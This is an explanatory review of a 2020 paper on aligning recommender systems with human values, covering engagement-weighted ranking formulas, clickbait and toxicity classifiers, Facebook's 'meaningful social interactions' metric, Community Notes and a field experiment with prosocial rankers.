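# "What are you optimizing for? Aligning Recommender Systems with Human Values" (Stray, Vendrov, Nixon, Adler and Hadfield-Menell)

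## The paper and the problem it poses

*What are you optimizing for?* (2020), by Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell, is a short paper on recommender systems, the software that picks and orders items for each user from a very large pool. Social media feeds, video sites, news aggregators and online shops all use them. The authors collect cases in which large companies changed a recommender to serve a human value, such as well-being, fairness or factual accuracy. They then look for a more systematic method in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act on the goals people actually have. A version with two more authors, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, followed in 2021.

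### How a feed gets its order

GroupLens, one of the first recommenders, collected ratings in the mid-1990s from readers of Usenet, then the internet's main discussion forum. Readers rated posts with a single keystroke, and GroupLens tried to predict which other posts each reader would rate highly, according to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose funders include Facebook and Google. Most large platforms now predict behaviour instead and rank items mainly by expected engagement. Engagement means the actions a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent watching.

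X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of its code. The system first gathers candidate posts. A developer's analysis of the January 2026 version, which PiunikaWeb (2026) reported, found two sources for them: the accounts a user follows, and the rest of the platform. A model with the same architecture as the chatbot Grok then estimates how likely this user is to like each candidate, reply to it, repost it or click through to the author's profile, and how long the user will spend reading it. The system multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results:

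ranking score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Each P is the estimated probability that this user takes that action on this post, and each w is a number the company sets. Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed.

The weights strongly affect which posts rank highest. CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics at New York University, pointed out that in the weights Twitter released in 2023, a like counted half as much as a retweet, while a reply that drew a response from the tweet's author counted as much as 75 retweets. In an invented example, a user has a 10% chance of liking one post and a 0.01% chance of replying and getting a response from its author. For a second post, the chances are 4% and 0.2%. If a retweet counts as 1, the first post scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 75 × 0.0001 = 0.0575, and the second scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 75 × 0.002 = 0.17. The second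 post ranks higher, although the user is two and a half times as likely to like the first.

No major platform had published such a formula before, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The Institute also warned that doubling a post's score need not double its audience, because reach depends on a feedback loop between users and the algorithm. X released more in August 2026, including the configuration of its models, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. A like now has a weight of 0.5 and each second of predicted viewing a weight of 0.004, so 125 seconds of predicted viewing count as much as a like predicted with certainty. This comparison comes from the blog analysis *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which treats it as arithmetic on coefficients and not as a guide to how people trade one action for another. Five more steps follow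 the weighted sum before a post gets its place. X has removed almost all hand-coded features from the model, so the weights are one of the clearer places where human judgment still enters the ranking.

Platforms rank this way because it keeps people on the platform. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is the best public summary of the evidence. It reports a day of discussion among 18 participants from seven major platforms and several research institutions. Stray is a co-author, so it is not an outsider's view. Several platforms reported long-running experiments in which some users got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. Those users spent much less time on the platform and came back less often, and the gap persisted for months or years. The published figures mostly cover time and views. In 2020, when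 Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed, their time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months.

These experiments do not isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because the ordinary feeds used many signals besides predicted engagement and the chronological feeds usually kept some quality filters. The experiments also studied people only as viewers, so they could not show how a chronological feed affects those who post.

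The results also don't give a company the right weights. Even if it cared only about retention, meaning whether users keep coming back over weeks or months, it would have to find the weights that maximise retention, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as a hard statistical problem with no agreed method. Experiments have to be large and long, so a company can try only a few combinations of weights. Observational data give more precise estimates, but differences between users introduce bias that is difficult to remove.

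The question in the paper's title therefore has several answers at the same company. The ranking formula maximises a weighted sum of predictions. Engineers deciding whether to launch a change look at clicks and views over a week or two. A team may have goals for six to twelve months, which it checks against a holdout group of users who stay on the old version. The company as a whole tracks daily users and revenue.

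### Two versions of one paper

Stray and Adler, then at the Partnership on AI, and Hadfield-Menell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, presented the paper in July 2020 at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In *Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning*, the workshop's organisers, Kulynych, Madras and colleagues (2020), started from the premise that the designers of a machine learning system usually have far more power over it than the people it affects. Their first example was recommender platforms that shape their users' preferences. They asked for papers of up to four pages and published no proceedings.

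In July 2021 a nearly identical text appeared on the preprint server arXiv, this time under five names. According to a footnote there, Vendrov and Nixon's names were withheld from the workshop version because of their employer. The 2020 text contains traces of their earlier work. In a 2019 forum post, *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon had suggested sending users a monthly summary of how they spent their time on a platform and letting them specify a mix they would prefer. The workshop paper has a similar idea, in which users review a summary of the past month and rate how happy they are with it.

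Citations commonly give 2021 as the year of the workshop too, wrongly. ICML lists *Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning* under its 2020 conference, and *Recommendations are a game*, an issue of the Interconnects newsletter from the week after that conference, quotes the paper at length and cites it as Stray et al., 2020. The date matters because the case studies describe what companies had disclosed by mid-2020.

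### A system with many principals

Three months before the workshop, Stray (2020) observed in *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* that virtually every AI algorithm works by maximising some metric, and that the wrong metric can cause a lot of harm. Clickbait is the simplest example. Early recommenders often optimised for clicks, which rewarded attention-grabbing titles whether or not the articles were any good. The software worked as designed, but a click is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that can't be measured directly, in this case whether the reader was glad to have found the article.

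The problem is how to specify values. A ranking score is built from predictions of what people will do, and somebody has to decide how to combine them so that the score reflects what people care about. More accurate predictions do not correct a poor choice, and switching to a new proxy can create a new problem. For example, Stray and colleagues suggest that optimizing for time spent in the app instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is harder to quantify.

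They treat this as an instance of the value alignment problem, which is how to ensure that an AI system's behaviour fits the values of its principal. The term "principal" comes from economics and law, where it means the person an agent acts for, as a lawyer acts for a client. A recommender has many principals, so Stray and colleagues define the recommender alignment problem as aligning recommendations with the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole.

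Those goals can conflict. A music service has to satisfy artists as well as listeners, or one group will leave. Driving directions can send traffic through a quiet neighbourhood, affecting residents who don't use the app. Users also care about what other users see, which is why they flag misinformation. Even if designers could measure perfectly what each person wants, they would still have to decide how to combine those preferences.

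Stray and colleagues look for "affordances that allow high-level, inclusive control" of what a system recommends, and decline to say which values should come first. An affordance is a feature that makes some action possible for the person using it. Declining to rank values is reasonable in a short paper, but it doesn't avoid the question, because any control that many people share needs a rule about whose input counts and for how much, and that rule favours some values over others. The authors come close to conceding this when they discuss participation, which they consider difficult because designers must identify everyone with a stake in the system, find a way to bring them in and settle the conflicts between them.

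Stray et al. review cases in which companies identify a concept such as clickbait, develop a procedure for detecting it, and adjust the recommender to show more or less of it. They propose four directions for going beyond this approach: useful measures of alignment, participation by the people affected, recommenders that learn values through interaction, and design around users' informed and considered judgments.

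### Recommenders as a proving ground

Vendrov and Nixon had made a more ambitious case for the same work in May 2019 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people debate which problems most deserve money and effort. They argued that better recommenders would help billions of users directly, but their main reason was that the work could help align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They thought that aligning recommenders and aligning AGI shared several technical parts, and that recommenders were the better place to learn because they were already widely used and researchers would quickly find out what worked.

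Robustness was one such part. Intelligence agencies try to influence elections through recommenders, and companies constantly try to raise their sites in search results, so a deployed system faces attackers with more resources than any internal test team. Another part was learning from human feedback. Millions of users give recommenders feedback of varying quality, and Vendrov and Nixon expected it to reflect more of the complexity of human values than the simple simulated environments used in alignment research did. They also saw a chance to study how people state goals in ordinary language, and how a system might explain its choices and ask users what they want.

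They guessed that aligning recommenders might solve 1–10% of the AGI alignment problem, but could imagine the share being 0.1% or 90%. To estimate the direct harm, they started from about 2.4 billion hours of use a day, or 100 million person-years each year. If misaligned recommendations made that time 1% worse, the loss would be a million years of healthy life annually. Vendrov added a note that he had very low confidence the figures meant anything.

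The post also described ways success could backfire. If people came to see recommenders as empathetic and dependable, they might hand more decisions to AI in general, but the techniques that earned this trust might stop working in more capable systems. Vendrov and Nixon called this false confidence. They also worried about dual use, because a control that can reduce anger can also increase it, and a company that understands its users' long-term goals can use that knowledge to build a more addictive product. Their third worry was partial alignment. A system that suppressed anger might also suppress warranted anger, such as the public response to the planning failures before Hurricane Katrina.

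The sharpest criticism came from Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, in the comments. Shah found only four links supporting the claim that recommenders do harm. Two went to news articles, one to a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and one to a paper on phones and cognitive capacity. Shah noted that email could explain that last paper's findings as easily as recommenders could. He argued that without a clear problem to fix, nobody can tell whether a given change will help or hurt, and that anyone whose real concern is AGI should work on AGI.

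Vendrov conceded that the evidence was "quite weak and speculative", and the post was corrected to say so in October 2021. He still supported the programme, and thought some changes, such as optimising for users' retrospective judgments, would probably do great good even if recommenders caused no particular harm. Shah replied that these changes might fail. A model trained on only a few thousand such judgments could give high marks to terrible content unlike anything in its data, or people might judge so sternly in retrospect that the system removed all the fun and they stopped using it.

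Shah and Vendrov also disagreed about whether recommenders resemble the AI systems that worry alignment researchers, a resemblance the proving-ground argument depends on. Shah thought alignment was centrally about systems that act deliberately and make plans in unfamiliar situations. Vendrov thought this already described the small but growing share of recommenders that learn by reinforcement (trial and reward). Shah thought most of these were better seen as repeating what had worked in the past.

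The concession weakens the paper less than the post. In 2020, Stray and colleagues had already called the evidence on filter bubbles, feeds that enclose people in views they share, weak, and a click doesn't show that an article was worthwhile, whether or not recommenders polarise anyone. Shah's point about not knowing whether a change will help or harm does apply to the paper, as it does to any attempt to build a value into a ranking system without a way to check the result.

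A commenter who worked on Netflix's recommender had much the same difficulty, and said he did not know what it would mean to measure how well a recommender was aligned with its users. Another commenter said research was not the obstacle, because the algorithms already did what their creators intended, which was to maximise engagement. Vendrov disagreed. He believed that most companies would optimise for a robust, well-validated measure of what users value if someone gave them one, even if short-term growth suffered somewhat, and he cited Twitter's call for research on the health of its conversations and Facebook's decision to demote news.

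## How platforms build a value into a ranking system

Stray and colleagues found three steps behind most of their cases. A company names a concept (identification), works out how to detect it (operationalization), and changes how much of it users see (adjustment). The paper calls current practice as a whole values engineering, which means training classifiers on human-made labels that express a value. A classifier is a model that estimates how likely an item is to belong to a category.

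### From clicks to a clickbait classifier

Identification starts with a bad outcome. In the paper's example, designers see that people keep opening misrepresented videos and leaving soon after, and they define "clickbait" to describe the problem.

The first attempts to detect clickbait relied on behaviour that platforms already recorded. Yahoo and Facebook used dwell time, the time a reader stays on a page before returning to the feed. Someone who comes back after three seconds was probably disappointed. Facebook also compared clicks with shares, since a post that many people open but few share may have been worse than its headline suggested.

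Both measures are easy to collect and harder to game than clicks alone, but they are crude. A weather forecast can satisfy a reader in three seconds, so a short visit doesn't always mean the reader was dissatisfied. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023) also pointed out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a later synthesis by a much larger group, that if older users read more slowly, dwell time will make them look more satisfied than they are.

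By 2020 Facebook and the news aggregator Flipboard had trained classifiers to detect clickbait. People label a set of posts as clickbait or not, and a model learns from these examples to estimate the probability that an unlabelled post is clickbait. Labels can come from paid workers or from users, for instance when users flag spam or answer a survey. Companies keep adding new labels as the content changes.

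The simplest adjustment is to subtract a penalty from the ranking score:

adjusted score = P(click) − w × P(clickbait)

Suppose post A has a click probability of 0.30 and a clickbait probability of 0.8, while post B has 0.20 and 0.1. A ranking based on clicks alone puts A first. With a penalty weight w of 0.2, A's score falls to 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.14 and B's to 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18, so B comes first.

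The result depends on the weight, which somebody has to choose. If the weight is below about 0.14, A stays on top. Putting B first also lowers the chance of a click on the top position from 30% to 20%. And the classifier can be wrong. If B is an honest post with a lively headline and the classifier gives it a clickbait probability of 0.7, B's score drops to 0.06 and A wins despite its own penalty.

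### Three places to intervene

The system applies a penalty like this one at serving, when it assembles a feed. The company can also remove items at this point, or have people review them first. Changes take effect immediately, and engineers can tune or reverse them without retraining the recommender. Facebook made such a change in 2021, when it stopped letting predicted comments and shares raise the rank of political posts, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The drawback is that every classification error directly affects a particular post and its author.

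The second option is to train the recommender on several objectives at once, such as attracting clicks and keeping clickbait rare. Stray and colleagues cite a 2019 video recommender as an example. A model trained this way can find combinations of items and users that a fixed penalty would miss. But it is harder to tell how much the new objective has changed any given feed, and changing the balance may require retraining the model.

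The third is the launch decision. The company tracks how much clickbait users see and favours product changes that reduce it, even if the ranking formula doesn't account for clickbait. This only requires measuring the system as a whole, so careful human labels on a sample of posts are enough. Tracking clickbait also reveals increases caused by changes made for other reasons. But the method is indirect, because the company can only choose among the changes its engineers propose.

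When a change improves the chosen value but lowers engagement, teams inside the company negotiate over whether the gain is worth it, as Stray and colleagues describe in their 2023 synthesis. After a launch, they often set a "guardrail", a limit on how far later changes may lower the measure of that value. Without one, another team could undo the improvement without noticing.

### What the classifiers achieve

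Stray and colleagues write that recommenders with learned classifiers are more effective than those with only hand-designed metrics. They attribute this to the larger quantity of human feedback and the more flexible model. They give no figures, and the paper does not include the further discussion they promise. The claim is plausible, since a model can learn from the wording of a headline, which a ratio of clicks to shares does not capture. Hand-designed measures have nonetheless remained in use. Cunningham and colleagues list several that Facebook has used alongside ratings by professionals, including one based on how much traffic a website receives from elsewhere and one based on its position in the network of links between sites.

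There is better evidence on the related question of whether quality terms help a platform at all. A quality term is a part of the ranking score that rewards or penalises an item for some property, regardless of who is looking at it. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of these terms. Removing the terms against clickbait and ad-filled pages made the biggest difference. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw around 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

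YouTube made the opposite change and got a matching result. It lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above the holdout group's.

The accounts that Cunningham and colleagues collected from internal documents and two books don't include the size of Facebook's two-year decline. The Facebook experiment removed several terms together, so it can't show whether learned classifiers outperform simpler measures. At both Facebook and YouTube, the direction of the effect depended on when the company measured it, and launch experiments typically run for one or two weeks. A company relying on the early activity figures would have dropped Facebook's clickbait penalty and rejected YouTube's change. On the longer-term evidence, both decisions would have been mistakes, even for a company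 that cared only about how much people used its product.

Clickbait is a favourable case, however. Tom Cunningham, that summary's lead author, distinguishes low-quality content from what he calls sensitive content. People tire of low-quality content such as clickbait, spam and scams, so a platform that penalises it can gain users in the long run. Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that sensitive content, such as nudity, hate speech and partisan posts, tends to attract people and keep them coming back. A platform that demotes it may lose activity, so it needs some other reason to do so, such as pressure from advertisers and regulators or the convictions of its own staff.

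### Toxicity

In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective, a model that scores a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. Twitter tested it as part of a measure of healthy conversation, and the New York Times used it to sort comments before moderators read them. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

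Problems can arise at the first step, defining the value. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. But in one experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, removing toxic content from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there. Some readers leave because of an insult and others stay to watch or join in, so the effect depends on the reader as well as the text.

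The labels also departed from the definition, which required a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. Under the instructions, raters could label a comment toxic if it met either condition, so the model learned a broader concept than Jigsaw's published definition. It also scored short texts without their context, and an early version rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Stray and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that such classifiers can misread comments in ways biased by race and gender.

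Jigsaw later retrained the model without publicly recording each change. When other researchers rescored a standard set of text prompts, around 10,000 had moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Anyone who tracked toxicity with a fixed cut-off could have seen a large improvement even though nobody was writing differently.

The service is due to close on December 31, 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

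### Misinformation

A rater can usually tell whether a comment is rude by reading it, but checking a video may require finding and interviewing a witness. Facebook therefore relied on professional fact-checking organisations, and on users who flagged false news, to rate individual articles, photos and videos. Its software then applied those ratings to near-copies, and it also used models to rate whole websites and accounts. Facebook reduced the reach of posts rated "false".

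This division of labour let a few human judgments cover many posts. Meta, Facebook's parent company, reported that 49.34 million pieces of content in the European Union received a fact-checking label in 2025. Mündges (2026) cites the figure in an opinion piece, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*.

Meta has ended the programme in the United States and replaced it with Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes on posts, and a note appears only if contributors who usually disagree rate it helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* page presents this as leaving the decision to the community. The change also removes the third step of the procedure, because a note adds information below a post without lowering the post's rank.

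The new programme is much smaller. Contributors produced a little over 50,000 notes in its first year and a half, compared with almost 50 million labelled items in Europe in a year. The European market is larger, but Mündges thinks the main reason for the difference is that each copy of a false post needs its own note and round of voting. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. The gap is wide, although this figure depends on which stories that website chose to check.

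A review of the notes from the month before the US midterm elections of November 2026 found that some corrected politicians, whose false posts Meta had not let fact-checkers flag. Many others offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of fact checks, according to Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*.

Professional fact-checking continues in other countries. According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026 as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there, with no timeline for doing so. The report came from the news agency AFP, which is one of Meta's fact-checking partners. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected that notes often rely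 on fact-checkers' work. The Board had earlier concluded, in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, that notes could improve online discussion if they were fast and numerous enough and had safeguards against manipulation.

### Playlists, news and well-being

Some of the paper's cases need no labelling of this kind. On music services, a few stars tend to get most of the attention. Spotify defined a playlist as fair if it contains songs by artists at different levels of popularity, and a company can count popularity without raters. But this kind of fairness is a property of the whole playlist rather than of any one song. Scoring whole lists is more complicated and takes more computation than scoring items one at a time, as Stray and colleagues noted in 2023.

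FD Mediagroep, the Dutch publisher of the financial newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, ran into the same difficulty. (*What are you optimizing for?* misnames it "FG Mediagroep".) *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020) describes how the company's developers, data scientists and journalists looked for editorial values that were important and feasible to build in. They chose two, fresh news and the ability to surprise readers, and tested only the first, which they considered low-risk. They passed over diversity and coverage, which would have required information about many articles at once and made pages load more slowly.

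The method was a reranking formula:

new score = 0.5 × predicted interest + 0.5 × recency

In late 2019, the team randomly assigned 1,108 readers to the old or the new ranking. A measure of how much the lists changed from one update to the next rose from 0.946 to 0.980. The ranking's accuracy, judged by how high it placed the articles people clicked, did not fall significantly in any of the three parts of the site where recommendations appeared. This is a modest result from a ten-day test with long-standing readers who had volunteered. Lu and colleagues conclude that they steered people towards fresher reading, but the freshness scores measure the recommended lists, not what people read.

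Stray and colleagues also present the modification as a way to increase coverage, the share of articles that the system recommends to at least one reader, but they seem to have merged two studies. In an earlier test with 115 readers, the unmodified recommender covered 77% of the day's articles, while the editors' front-page selection covered 30%. Much of that difference is to be expected, because the test compared 115 personal lists with a single list for everyone. The later addition of recency to the formula did not change coverage significantly.

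Researchers at the telecommunications company Telefonica tried to improve the well-being of people using a mobile health app by matching activities to their personalities, for example by suggesting social activities to extroverts. Stray and colleagues report that this could meaningfully improve well-being, without saying by how much. Labeling the activities alone would not be enough for this approach, because it depends on how well an activity fits a particular person.

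These cases follow the three steps but fit the definition of values engineering poorly, because an artist's popularity and an article's publication time come from records and don't require a human rater's judgment. The three-step description fits the paper's evidence better than the paper's emphasis on trained classifiers does.

### A reactive method

Stray and colleagues criticise the whole practice as reactive, because companies deal with problems one at a time, often after they have become widespread. In 2019, for example, Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly copied and reposted material that had already drawn high engagement. The pages had already built their audiences by the time Facebook identified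 the problem.

The procedure also takes months, if not years, because it requires user research, a new metric, a labelled dataset and a trained model. That is too slow to serve billions of people in millions of communities with different needs. Designers act on the problems they can see, which tend to be those that affect them and their social circles, and their moral views then shape how they define the values. Even at FD Mediagroep, which brought journalists into the discussion, readers had no part in choosing the values.

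Language models have made the second step much faster, because a designer can describe a category in a written prompt instead of collecting thousands of labelled examples. For the review of election notes, Mantzarlis had a small commercial model, Claude Haiku, read 6,519 notes and decide whether each was about US politics. He checked 5% of them by hand and agreed with the model 90% of the time. That is useful for one journalist's project, but a program that always answered "no" would have agreed with him roughly three-quarters of the time, since only about a quarter of the notes were political. Categories such as hate speech are harder to classify, and errors there can make people lose their audience.

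Participants in the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues expected generative AI to make labeling cheaper and faster, but did not settle how far people should stay involved in individual decisions. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online discussion, one poster wrote that customers now use a language-model feature instead of Jigsaw's model and can adapt it to each community. This partly addresses the complaint about scale, because a small group can write its own definition of an unacceptable comment without waiting for a company to build a dataset.

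Prompting a language model to act as a classifier doesn't remove the dependence that troubled Perspective's users, because a community that relies on another company's model may find that it has changed or been withdrawn. Someone also still has to decide which problems need a classifier and how heavily to penalise what it finds. The 2023 synthesis by Stray and colleagues begins its account of the procedure after someone has chosen a value to prioritise, and describes that choice as a major open problem. Product teams usually pick the metrics. If they also write the prompts, they can respond sooner to the problems they notice, but the problems they overlook will still go unaddressed.

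## Checking whether a change served the value

A company can use a classifier to check whether its users see less clickbait, but it needs some measure of how those users are doing to find out whether they are better off. In 2020, Stray and colleagues proposed four research directions, the first of which was to find such measures. They accepted that no single definition of value would suit every recommender, but many values are widely shared, and other fields already have ways of measuring some of them.

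### Measures from public policy

Governments use well-being metrics to judge their policies, and a standard from the IEEE, an association of engineers, collects many of the metrics that apply best to AI systems. Development economists also measure agency, roughly people's ability to pursue their own goals. These measures combine how people say they feel ("I am tired"), what they say they did ("I went to work today") and statistics such as the unemployment rate. Stray and colleagues left open which measures suit which recommender. They expected standard datasets or test protocols for each domain to speed up the work greatly.

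POPROX, a platform for testing news recommenders on people who use it regularly, now does something similar by surveying its users before, during and after each study. Its developers write in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) that they know of little or no published research on how users' experience of a recommender changes over time, or how long an intervention takes to have an effect.

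The effects of a change need to be tracked over time because the recommender also responds to it. One short-video platform wanted people to use it less at night, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it raised the ranking scores of clips in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared randomly selected users who got this boost with users who didn't. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Their explanation is that the recommender had shown some users too few celebrity videos to detect their interest in them, and that the campaign supplied the missing data, which led the system to recommend more such videos. The campaign would have looked like a success if the platform had only counted the reminders it delivered.

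Most proxies can fail in a similar way. A company picks a proxy because it correlates with the value in the company's existing data. Once the system ranks by that proxy, it favours whatever raises the proxy most easily, which may have little to do with the value.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the goal of Facebook's product managers would change from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact more with friends and family. The company rebuilt its News Feed ranking around a measure called meaningful social interactions (MSI).

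Facebook's stated aim was well-being. Stray summarised research at the time, which suggested that scrolling passively through posts could make people feel worse, while messaging and commenting among people who care about each other could be good for them. A month before the announcement, Facebook had said in *Hard Questions* (2017) that it wanted the site to be for "meaningful interactions with your friends and family". Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

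Hagey and Horwitz also found a business motive in leaked internal documents, which they reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Wall Street Journal, 2021). Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people had been writing fewer personal posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. In a training video, one employee mentioned an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. The two motives are compatible as long as the interactions that keep people active are also good for them.

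Facebook used a point system to measure success. A like earned 1 point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

Leaving the multipliers aside, a post with 100 likes scores 100, and a post with 20 likes and 10 long comments scores 20 × 1 + 10 × 30 = 320. If the comments congratulate a couple on their new baby, the second post probably did mean more to people. But it would get the same score if the comments came from cousins insulting each other over immigration.

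In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that divisive material was spreading best. A BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's data scientists took up his complaint in a memo, and its researchers heard similar ones from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. A party that has become more negative has a reason to blame an algorithm, but the researchers also heard such complaints in Spain, Taiwan and India.

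### The results Facebook already had

Stray and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no outcome information about MSI had been published. Facebook had been collecting it since 2018, and Cunningham and colleagues later assembled some of it from leaked documents. The company surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group held out from it for six months. In a holdout test the same year, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%.

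A survey of that size can detect very small differences, which researchers usually express in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. As a rule of thumb, a study needs about 16/d² people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. If Facebook's two groups had 50,000 people each, the survey would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. A smaller holdout group would have made the test less sensitive, but it would still have been very likely to detect a large gain in well-being.

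People in the holdout group kept the old ranking, but they could still read the same publishers and parties, some of whom were now writing for the new ranking. If angrier posts made everyone's feed worse, comparing the two groups would not show that harm.

Other internal findings were mixed. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, but in repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had declined. The business results were better. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly than before and the number of daily users mostly improved.

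Facebook's data scientists proposed several repairs. One removed a boost for posts that were likely to draw comments or shares as they passed down a long chain of reshares. Early tests on civic and health content reduced the spread of false material, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to testing this. But according to Stepanov's memo, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI, its measure of "meaningful social interactions", to stand in for well-being, and was prepared to reject a change meant to protect users if it lowered that measure too much.

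Facebook disputed this account. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then the company's vice president of global affairs, denied that it ignored inconvenient research. He accused the newspaper of selective quotation and argued that the drawbacks of some proposed fixes outweighed their benefits. A spokesperson quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* added that partisan divisions were growing long before Facebook existed, and that research showed meaningful engagement with friends and family on the platform was better for well-being than the alternative.

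Clegg has a point about selection, because leaked memos show what worried their writers. His answer about partisan divisions is weaker, because Facebook's staff had warned about what publishers and parties were posting, which is a narrower charge than causing a country's divisions. Even if friendly conversation is good for people, that doesn't show that ranking by MSI produced more of it, and Facebook had found no gain in well-being in its own survey.

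### Five rankers tested from outside

Researchers outside a company can't normally change how it ranks posts, but they can change what a browser displays. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension that intercepted the top posts on a user's screen, sent them to the researchers' server and displayed them again with some posts reordered, removed or added. The experiment ran on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election and randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five rankers.

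The team's main concern was affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Participants rated each party's voters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) on a "feeling thermometer" and said how comfortable they were having friends from each side. Other questions came from a five-item well-being index and an existing survey of good and bad experiences on social media. The team judged all five rankers with the same questions and against one control group, which comes close to the shared protocol that the 2020 paper called for.

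The table shows each ranker's effect compared with the control group. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes a day. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | What it did | Polarization | Reported experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments showing qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
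| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults and moral outrage | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** |
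| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news sources | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 |

Across all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The thermometer gap, which averaged about 40 points, narrowed by 1.5 points. In the United States, that gap has been widening by about 0.6 points a year, so the change equals about two and a half years of that trend. The evidence is fairly weak. The combined index is significant at the 5% level, but the thermometer result alone is not. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although the team found no sign that any ranker made people more likely to drop out.

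The gap seems to have narrowed because people felt a little warmer towards the other party and a little cooler towards their own. A platform that tracked only the gap would count both changes as progress.

People's reported experience of the platforms got worse by 0.038 standard deviations. Well-being (−0.003) and knowledge of the news (−0.024) did not measurably change. The team designed Add News to make people better informed. It did not measurably do that, but it had the largest estimated effect on polarization and the worst on experience. The team suggests that news can be depressing to read. A platform that adopted this ranker would have to decide how much unpleasantness to accept for a small drop in partisan hostility, which well-being surveys can't determine.

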